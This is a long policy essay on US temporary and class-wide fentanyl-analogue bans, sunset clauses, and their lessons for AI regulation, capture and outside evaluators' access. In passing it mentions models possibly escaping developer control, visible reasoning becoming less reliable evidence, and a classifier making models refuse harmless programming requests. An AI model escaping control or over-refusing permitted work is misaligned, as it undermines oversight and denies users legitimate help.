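In an emergency, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can ban a new substance within weeks on limited evidence. The ban ends after two or three years unless officials make the full case for it, much as a company loses a conditional approval unless it supplies more evidence. For at least three substances, officials checked the evidence and lifted the ban. In 2018 the DEA used the same power to ban thousands of fentanyl-like substances at once. Congress extended that ban ten times and then made it permanent.

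### A ban on 30 days' notice

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I is the strictest and covers drugs such as heroin that have a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. In the 1980s, it typically took 6 to 12 months to add a dangerous new drug to a schedule after police identified it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Traffickers used that time to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to scheduled drugs but slightly different chemical structures, so the schedules did not cover them.

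Congress responded in 1984 with temporary scheduling, under 21 USC 811(h). The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) compares it with the ordinary procedure:

| | Ordinary scheduling | Temporary scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for acting | The drug meets the criteria for a schedule | The ban is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" |
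| Evidence | Eight factors, including the drug's effects on the body | Three factors: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health |
| Health department | Can block the listing | Can comment |
| Public | Notice and comment | 30 days' notice |
| Duration | No limit | Two years, plus one if permanent proceedings have begun |
| Court review | Available once the rule is final | No direct challenge |

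The DEA must still find that the drug meets the criteria for Schedule I, and it cannot use the power on an approved medicine.

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a drug called Euphoria while it was under a temporary ban. They argued that Congress had given away too much of its power to define crimes. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the law only postpones a direct challenge until the permanent rule, and that a defendant can contest a temporary ban at trial. The option of a trial is little help to a chemist who wants to study a banned substance, because the chemist would have to risk prison to get a ruling. When the Court ruled, the delay could last at most 18 months. Congress has since doubled the time limits, so it can now last three years.

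The DEA has reversed some temporary bans. In 1985 it banned benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl because they resembled fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. It lifted the bans in 1986 after finding no evidence that people would abuse them. It banned a stimulant called TFMPP in September 2002 and released it in March 2004, after the health department evaluated the drug and did not recommend controlling it. The end date helped because officials needed a scientific evaluation from another department to keep the ban.

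### From single substances to a whole class

Between 2015 and 2017 the DEA issued six temporary orders against nine variants of fentanyl. The DEA explained in the Federal Register (2017) that after each order, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule and traffickers sold the result as a "noncontrolled" substance. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, the group that includes fentanyl, more than doubled, from 9,945 in the 12 months to January 2016 to 20,145 in the next 12.

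The DEA therefore banned a whole class of substances. It named five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one ring of atoms with another, and defined a "fentanyl-related substance" as any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of them. The definition covers thousands of substances, many of which nobody has ever made. The DEA wrote to the health department about its plan on 6 November 2017, gave public notice on 29 December and issued the order on 6 February 2018, 92 days after the letter and 39 days after the notice.

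The law requires the DEA to consider a drug's history and current pattern of abuse, and a substance that doesn't exist yet has neither. The DEA answered that the evidence was consistent across the class, because substances with these changes had been found to act like fentanyl. That prediction is reasonable, but banning a whole class stretches a procedure that Congress wrote for individual drugs.

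Prosecutors could already pursue unlisted variants under the Analogue Act of 1986, which lets them treat a substance as a Schedule I drug if its structure and effects are substantially similar to those of a listed drug. They have to prove the similarity in every case with expert witnesses, and juries have disagreed about the same substance. The class ban removed the need to prove similar effects, which made prosecution cheaper and more predictable but also took away a defence from anyone caught with a harmless variant.

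### Ten extensions

The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020. Throckmorton (2021), a senior FDA official, testified to Congress in *The Overdose Crisis* that on 4 February the DEA asked the health department to evaluate the class. On the last day, Congress extended the ban until 6 May 2021 through the *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act*. The act also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to study the ban's effects and recommend how to release harmless substances quickly.

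GAO published its report 24 days before the new deadline, and Congress extended the ban again. The FDA meanwhile concluded that it could not evaluate the class because there were too many possible substances, it had data on fewer than 30, and some of those it had tested did not act like opioids. Without that evaluation, the DEA could not make the ban permanent, so the decision fell to Congress.

Some of the later extensions were brief and were passed as part of spending laws. In December 2021, a stopgap spending bill moved the deadline by three weeks, from 28 January to 18 February 2022 (Eglovitch, *Legislators have mixed views on whether to classify fentanyl*, 2021). The tenth extension was also part of a spending act, in March 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, 2025). A member who wanted to end the ban would have had to vote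 against funding the government.

The U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the class ban permanent on 16 July 2025. By then the ban had lasted almost seven and a half years, although the DEA alone could have kept it in force for at most three.

### The evidence gathered in the meantime

The best evidence on the ban's effects comes from GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). In 2016 and 2017, police laboratories reported 7,058 encounters with fentanyl variants not banned by name. In 2018 and 2019 they reported 787, a fall of 89%. However, the DEA had banned 11 variants by name shortly before the class order, and the second figure leaves out 5,065 reports of those 11. If the first figure includes those variants, counting them in both periods gives a fall from 7,058 to 5,852, or 17%. GAO did not try to establish the cause.

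In May 2019, China also banned fentanyl-related substances as a class. US border officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its variants arriving from China in fiscal year 2018 and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal year 2020. Over the same period, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Traffickers had begun importing the ingredients into Mexico and making fentanyl there. Seizures from China had started to fall before the ban took effect, so the ban can explain only part of the change.

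Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that overdose deaths had continued to rise sharply under the class ban, though most of these deaths probably involved ordinary fentanyl, which was already controlled. A study of 28 states and the District of Columbia found that in 2018 deaths involving fentanyl rose while deaths involving its variants fell. The ban may have pushed traffickers back towards fentanyl itself. If so, it worked against new variants but saved few lives.

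Prosecutors hardly used the ban at first, bringing eight cases under it by December 2020. Courts sentenced two people for trafficking fentanyl-related substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl. The low numbers could mean that the ban deterred trafficking or that it was unnecessary. Federal agencies don't generally record which cases depend on the class ban, so Congress kept renewing it without regular figures on its use.

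### Harmless and useful substances

Small changes to an opioid molecule can reverse its effect. Naloxone, which revives people after an overdose, has a similar structure to opioids such as oxycodone but blocks the receptors that they activate. The R Street Institute's *When it comes to fentanyl-related substances, testing—not classwide scheduling—could save lives* argues that banning a class of substances without testing its members could therefore lead to deaths by delaying new treatments.

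The early evidence favoured the DEA. By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 of the banned substances, and all 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But the DEA had learned of these substances through police laboratories, and traffickers choose substances that work as drugs, so the 15 are weak evidence about the thousands that nobody has sold. By December 2021 the FDA had studied more than 25 substances and found one that did not activate the opioid receptor at all. Throckmorton told Congress that this substance might be able to reverse overdoses.

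The variants that the DEA has listed by name provide another indication. Of the 31 that would otherwise fall within the class, five (16%) have a medical use, including remifentanil, a painkiller for surgery. The share among untested substances could be very different, since companies developed some of these five as medicines. Later laboratory work also supports the objection. *Structural Determinants of μ‑Opioid Receptor Antagonism and Respiratory Liability in Phenylfentanyl Analogues* describes animal tests in which five relatives of fentanyl clearly blocked morphine's pain relief, though the class ban may not cover them.

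Scientists can still study a Schedule I substance with the DEA's permission. In the first two years, the DEA approved all 28 applicants seeking to study fentanyl-related substances, and the federal review took a median of about two months. With state and university approvals, the process can take more than a year. Researchers told GAO that this burden discourages such work, and the approval figures don't count those who gave up.

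More than 100 civil rights groups also objected that the class ban would expose more people to mandatory minimum sentences, according to a hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2021).

The federal agencies had proposed a way to correct mistaken bans. If the health department found that a substance had little or no potential for abuse, the Justice Department would have 90 days to remove the controls on it or move it to a less strict schedule. The 2025 law left this out (Congressional Research Service, *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, 2025). It did make research easier by letting some scientists who already hold a permit begin work on a new substance within 30 days of notifying the DEA. But anyone who discovers that a banned substance is harmless must use the ordinary procedure to get the ban lifted.

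### Whether an end date leads to a review

Expiry dates worked differently for single drugs and for the class. The ban on TFMPP could not continue without an evaluation, which the health department could finish in time. No evaluation of the class was feasible, and Congress could renew that ban without new evidence. The first extension did produce a useful study, but five years later Congress passed a permanent law without the quick release procedure the study was meant to inform.

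Other temporary laws have had mixed results. Congress put end dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act. In 2006 it made 14 permanent and extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. Most US states passed sunset laws in the late 1970s that would close public agencies on set dates unless legislators renewed them. Many states later dropped or suspended the reviews, which took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. Texas has kept its system and employs permanent staff to do the reviews. These prominent cases don't show how often temporary laws are renewed in general, but they suggest that how well a review works depends more on staff and evidence than on the end date.

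In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the law fellow Kevin Frazier describes how legislators can use a sunset clause to win over opponents by promising a later review. The temporary law can still become permanent if the political mood changes or the evaluation omits something important. Companies may also hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could soon expire.

Frazier also gives figures on reviews of existing US regulations, which agencies carry out without an end date. Nine agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases. Frazier infers from the second figure that legislators probably make many mistakes too, which goes too far, because a clarification need not correct a mistake and agencies may have picked rules they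 already wanted to change. The two sets of results do show that mandatory reviews can produce very different amounts of change.

### A worked example of acting now or waiting

An authority might have a finding with a 40% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the danger does 10 units of harm a month until someone acts. If it is mistaken, a rule based on it does 4 units of harm a month through lost benefits and wasted effort. The authority will learn in six months whether the finding is correct.

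| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Wait six months | 0.4 × 10 × 6 = 24 |
| Adopt a rule that expires after six months | 0.6 × 4 × 6 = 14.4 |
| Adopt a rule that takes 60 months to repeal | 0.6 × 4 × 60 = 144 |

The expiring rule leads to the smallest loss, and the long-lasting one leads to by far the largest. The calculation assumes that a rule stops all the harm, that the authority renews a confirmed rule without a gap, that a mistaken rule expires, and that an authority that waits can act as soon as it learns the truth. The harm of 10 is net of compliance costs, so it could represent damage of 12 minus compliance costs of 2.

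The expiring rule has a lower expected loss than waiting only when the chance that the finding is real is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. At 20%, the expected loss is 12 for waiting and 19.2 for the expiring rule.

Even a small chance of routine renewal can eliminate the expiring rule's advantage over waiting. If a mistaken rule has an 8% chance of being renewed and lasting the full 60 months, the expiring rule's expected loss rises to about 24.8, slightly more than that of waiting. The advantage would also disappear if a sound rule lapsed for 2.4 months before legislators restored it.

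Slow lawmaking, by contrast, makes waiting worse. If the authority waits six months and then takes four years to make a rule, which is the average for the US rules that GAO studied, the harm from waiting is 0.4 × 10 × 54 = 216. Even the rule that takes 60 months to repeal would then be better than waiting. An authority that already has emergency powers can therefore reasonably wait longer than one that needs a new law.

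Expiring bans also rely on officials learning the facts before the end date. Two years after the class ban began, officials knew more about a few substances but could not say what most of the class would do. For an AI model, six months might be enough to find out whether a particular jailbreak gives attackers real help, but probably not enough to find out whether the model might someday escape its developer's control. In the second case, legislators would have to decide again at the end date with much the same evidence.

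### Sunset clauses in AI law

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, had a sunset clause and was due to expire in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty at the same time, which is closer to the intended use of a sunset clause than the fentanyl extensions were. However, chatbot disclosure is a much easier subject to regulate than catastrophic risk.

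Some proposals in Congress would limit state AI laws only for a set period. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many of these laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The June 2026 discussion draft set a three-year limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws has no end date. The Act's emergency orders do expire, and the Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on current facts. This condition gives the end date much of its value, because the Secretary could not just repeat the original finding.

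Frazier wants AI laws to specify the evaluation period, the criteria for renewal and the size of the vote needed to renew. He suggests that university law centres could do the evaluations. The centres would bring independence and staff, but they would need access to test results and incident reports that companies keep confidential. He also proposes "sunrise clauses", under which a law takes effect only once the regulator can enforce it. This could prevent arbitrary enforcement by an unprepared agency, but it could also delay protection indefinitely if legislators never funded the agency. A sunrise clause would therefore suit a detailed licensing system better than an emergency power.

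Legislators could limit the damage from a lapse by letting only part of a law expire. For example, a law could permanently require developers to test whether their models help with cyberattacks, while the list of required tests expired every 12 months. If the agency failed to renew the list, developers would still have to test, using methods they could defend. To renew it, the agency would have to publish what the tests had found and which harmful models they had missed. Congress could also bar spending bills from extending the list.

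A rule that covers a class of models also needs a quick way to exempt models that turn out to be harmless. The EU's AI Act has one in principle, because a provider can argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. A US law could add the kind of deadline Congress left out of the fentanyl law, though for AI models it would have to be shorter than 90 days.

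## The risks of regulatory capture and premature lock-in

An expiry date makes officials review a rule, but they may have to judge it on evidence from the companies it binds. That dependence is one source of regulatory capture. Rules that are easy to change protect against the other main risk, premature lock-in, but are also easier for companies to weaken.

### How companies steer regulation

Lobbying is the most visible method. Companies meet officials, pay for campaigns and offer finished legal text, as Anthropic did with the draft bill it circulated in Congress. Legislators need to hear from the people who build the models, and lobbying does less harm when opponents can answer it. Most opponents of Anthropic's draft could respond only after Politico published it.

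Officials also depend on companies for information. A developer knows which tests it ran, which ones it abandoned and what its unreleased models can do. It can influence a rule by choosing what to tell officials, who may not realise that anything is missing.

People who move from a company to a regulator may bring the company's assumptions with them, and an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to offend it. But banning such moves would hurt the regulator, since many of the people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them. A waiting period between jobs is a reasonable compromise. Auditors face similar pressure when the company they audit pays them and can replace them the next year. This is the main worry about the auditors in the FRONTIER Act.

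Rules can also help large companies by burdening smaller ones. The R Street Institute describes how established companies can gain market share or pricing power by "raising their rivals' costs". A compulsory $5 million audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 10% if it earns $50 million.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It also expects other groups to pressure an AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, because AI threatens their business. They might ask for "safety" rules that mainly protect their own incomes. The framework treats this as a reason not to have a central AI regulator, but a narrow remit would meet much of the objection, because groups such as lawyers have little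 to gain from a rule on testing models for help with biological weapons.

### Interviews, comments and news coverage

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave an early account of industry influence on US AI policy, based on observational data and semi-structured interviews with 17 policy experts. Fifteen experts described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven thought that officials deferred to the industry because of its status, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

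These experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. A company can therefore capture policy by preventing a rule, as well as by shaping one to keep rivals out. The sample was small, and the interviews are better evidence of what experts feared than of what companies achieved, because the counts only show how many people mentioned a method.

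Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture, a more specific problem in which companies gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material. They examined 40 US consultations on AI and 2,664 substantial comments, using a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations.

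This is good evidence that companies don't overwhelm agencies through public comments alone, but it reveals little about their total influence, because the study measured what commenters supplied and not what agencies did with it. A company that can explain its position in a private meeting has less need to cite evidence in a public comment. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work by Susan Yackee and others, finding that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules.

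In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) analysed news articles from around the time of large international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the methods resemble those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show that companies use a method, but it is poor evidence of whether the method changed a law, and it misses what companies do in private.

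Daniel Carpenter has made the point that even a rule that gives companies exactly what they asked for isn't proof of capture. This matters for AI because developers are sometimes right about their own technology. A convincing case for capture would need to show that industry pressure changed the rule and that the public was worse off as a result.

### Whether speed makes capture worse

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture. It argues that the danger is greatest where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators and a few firms control most of the resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. An agency with a week to respond to a finding will probably call the developer, which has the model, the test results and the staff who can explain them. A university or a small charity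 may not hear about the decision until it is final.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how few people may take part in turning a finding into a binding order. Amazon, both an investor in Anthropic and a rival, supplied the finding. Anthropic then negotiated the fix with officials in private. Its customers and other researchers had no formal opportunity to comment on the order or the terms for lifting it.

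Slow procedures are also biased, because only organisations with permanent staff can follow a proposal for four years. Ordinary people do comment on AI policy, but mostly in a form that agencies find hard to use. Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 comments as too short to be likely to contain much substance, and individuals had written about 80% of them. Even a detailed comment may have little effect. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Delay also helps companies that want no rule at all, and having no rule was one of the main outcomes that Wei's experts feared.

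Making rules quickly favours the people officials already know, while a long process gives an advantage to those with the resources to wait. An agency can reduce both problems by acting quickly and taking comments afterwards, as the FAA does with emergency directives. But outsiders cannot comment usefully without seeing the evidence, and AI companies often decide how much of it can be published.

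### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators. One person familiar with past negotiations said that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

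In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. Anthropic set less strict terms in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the terms, Anthropic gave up any veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data and details of model architecture.

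In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their agreements.

| Evaluation | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June | GPT-5.6 Sol and its written reasoning, through a remote connection | OpenAI had to approve the text |
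| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact information in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six staff for four months, within agreed areas | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | A handful of models for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that it uses only internally |

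OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. After a delay of two or three months, a report could describe a model that customers no longer use.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further restriction on Apollo, which can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an evaluator from presenting office gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement that only employees can attest to. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI is not supposed to request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

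The most important improvement since June is the right to describe what is missing. METR used it on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The terms for this assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

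On 27 November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter dated 4 December, refusing to provide the unredacted report or the missing information and saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

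Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence deserves some weight. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and publishing its methods could help rivals do the same. But this doesn't justify keeping the evidence from every public authority. Anthropic could give a confidential copy to the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on safety. Transluce will give its full report to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps OpenAI oversee itself but doesn't let a government check the findings.

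OpenAI's terms have disappointed many researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports their view that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Mowshowitz makes the same criticism but also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the chosen groups are credible.

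The companies still choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that causes them trouble. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant each request for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Payment varies more. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies supply access and computing credit. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI either. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Goodfire, the fourth group at OpenAI, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion. That suggests Goodfire values its independence,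 but also that an evaluator may have financial interests beyond its fee.

These reports can alert an authority to a danger, but the authority may struggle to base a rule on them. If a developer challenged the rule in court, officials would have to defend it without the evidence that had persuaded the evaluator, while the developer would have that evidence and could choose which parts to reveal.

### The wrong threshold, test or safeguard

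Officials with good evidence can still write the wrong rule into law. The EU's compute threshold shows how a cutoff can become outdated, since far more models exceed it now than when legislators chose it. This kind of mistake is fairly easy to correct legally because the authority only has to change a number, but it may be harder politically because some companies will have planned their models around the old one.

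A test can lose its value even if nobody changes it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automated checks test whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software developers reviewed the problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automated checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

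The benchmark lasted about 18 months. If an agency had started an ordinary rule based on it in August 2024 and taken the average four years, the rule would have been ready in August 2028, two and a half years after OpenAI abandoned the test.

Suppose the rule had required stronger security for any model scoring above 90%. If the checks for 60 of the 500 problems rejected correct fixes, a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 88% and avoid the requirement. A weaker model that had memorised the expected answers might score 95%. The agency couldn't solve this by moving the threshold, because the scores would no longer rank the models correctly.

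Keeping the questions secret makes memorisation harder, but a secret test can still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. The simulated developers learned which investments raised their scores, even if customers needed something else. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded. The researchers use the simulation to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real companies will do.

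A law can also require a good test at the wrong time. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If a rule required testing only shortly before release, companies could comply with it while dangers that arise earlier went untested. Models' visible reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of what they are doing, so a rule that relied on it would become less effective over time.

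Regular password changes are a familiar example of the wrong safeguard. US government guidance encouraged organisations to require them in the early 2000s. Many users responded with predictable changes, such as adding a number at the end, and in 2017 the government advised against routine changes. The payment card industry's security standard still kept requiring a new password every 90 days. The rule was convenient because auditors could easily check the date of the last change, but it did little for security. The first 737 MAX directive was a more dangerous mistake because it relied on pilots to compensate for faulty software.

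The June order could have led to a similar mistake with AI. If the Commerce Department had required every developer to copy Anthropic's new classifier, other models would also have begun refusing harmless programming requests more often. Developers with a better defence would have had to install the classifier anyway or ask for an exemption.

### How waiting locks in industry practice

Governments that wait for better evidence also risk lock-in, because companies keep making decisions in the meantime, and those decisions can become the standard. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both rely on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

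*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so legislators could require considerably more of each company while asking only for what at least one had already promised.

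The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and new frameworks may differ from the versions in the study. Judging such a young industry by nuclear power standards may also be harsh. Even so, the study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several measured risk relative to competitors. If each developer may accept whatever risk its rivals already take, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

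The same could happen with access for outside evaluators. In January 2027, the EU's AI Office will discuss when a company may delay or redact an evaluator's report. By then, the companies' own agreements will be among the few working examples, and developers may object to anything stricter as impractical. By waiting, officials would gain more experience, but mostly under terms that the companies helped to set.

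### Remedies that conflict

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate quickly if it becomes necessary. Governments would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models before release and use definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible. That is plausible for reporting, but compulsory tests before every release could delay developers.

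Putting principles in the statute and details in guidance is the most direct protection against lock-in. An agency could stop using an outdated benchmark within weeks, without asking the legislature. But this also makes capture easier, because a small group of specialists, many of whom work for developers, can change the guidance with little public attention. The agency should publish each change with its reasons and a record of its meetings with companies. The legislature should also keep a minimum duty in the statute, such as independent testing for dangerous capabilities, so that the agency cannot remove it through guidance.

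When a threshold can move in both directions, every review gives companies another chance to ask for an exemption. A threshold that officials can only raise is worse, because all the lobbying will be for covering fewer models. If officials can also lower it, people who want stricter rules can lobby for that.

Expiry dates make it easier to remove a mistaken rule, but they can also make it easier for a company to defeat a sound one. The company normally needs a majority to repeal a permanent rule, but may only need to delay the vote on renewing a temporary one. The legislature could allow a single extension of, say, 90 days if the agency misses its review, provided the agency explains the delay. This would prevent an accidental lapse without making renewal automatic.

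Publishing the evidence helps prevent both capture and lock-in because outsiders can see whether a test still works and whether officials relied too heavily on one company. An agency can release its methods, results and reasons while withholding attack details and secret test questions, and it can let a second public body check the withheld material. The law could also require companies to send evaluators' full reports to the government, including anything they remove from the public version.

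Independent testing capacity has fewer drawbacks, apart from its cost. A regulator with its own testers doesn't have to accept a developer's explanation of a result, and it may notice that a benchmark is becoming less informative before the industry admits it. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding and more technical expertise in government and civil society. A levy on developers could pay for outside evaluators, as it could for the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would still need to wait before taking jobs at companies they had judged, and their salaries would have to be high enough for them to afford the wait.

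Rights of appeal correct mistaken decisions, but they can also push a regulator towards leniency. A developer will appeal against an order that is too strict, while the people at risk from a lenient decision may not know about it or have the legal right to challenge it. US law already lets the public petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, but sets no fixed deadline for a reply. An AI law could give the agency 30 days to answer petitions supported by a new test result, and require it to explain any refusal in writing. A developer's appeal shouldn't automatically suspend an emergency order, but a judge should be able to hear it within days.
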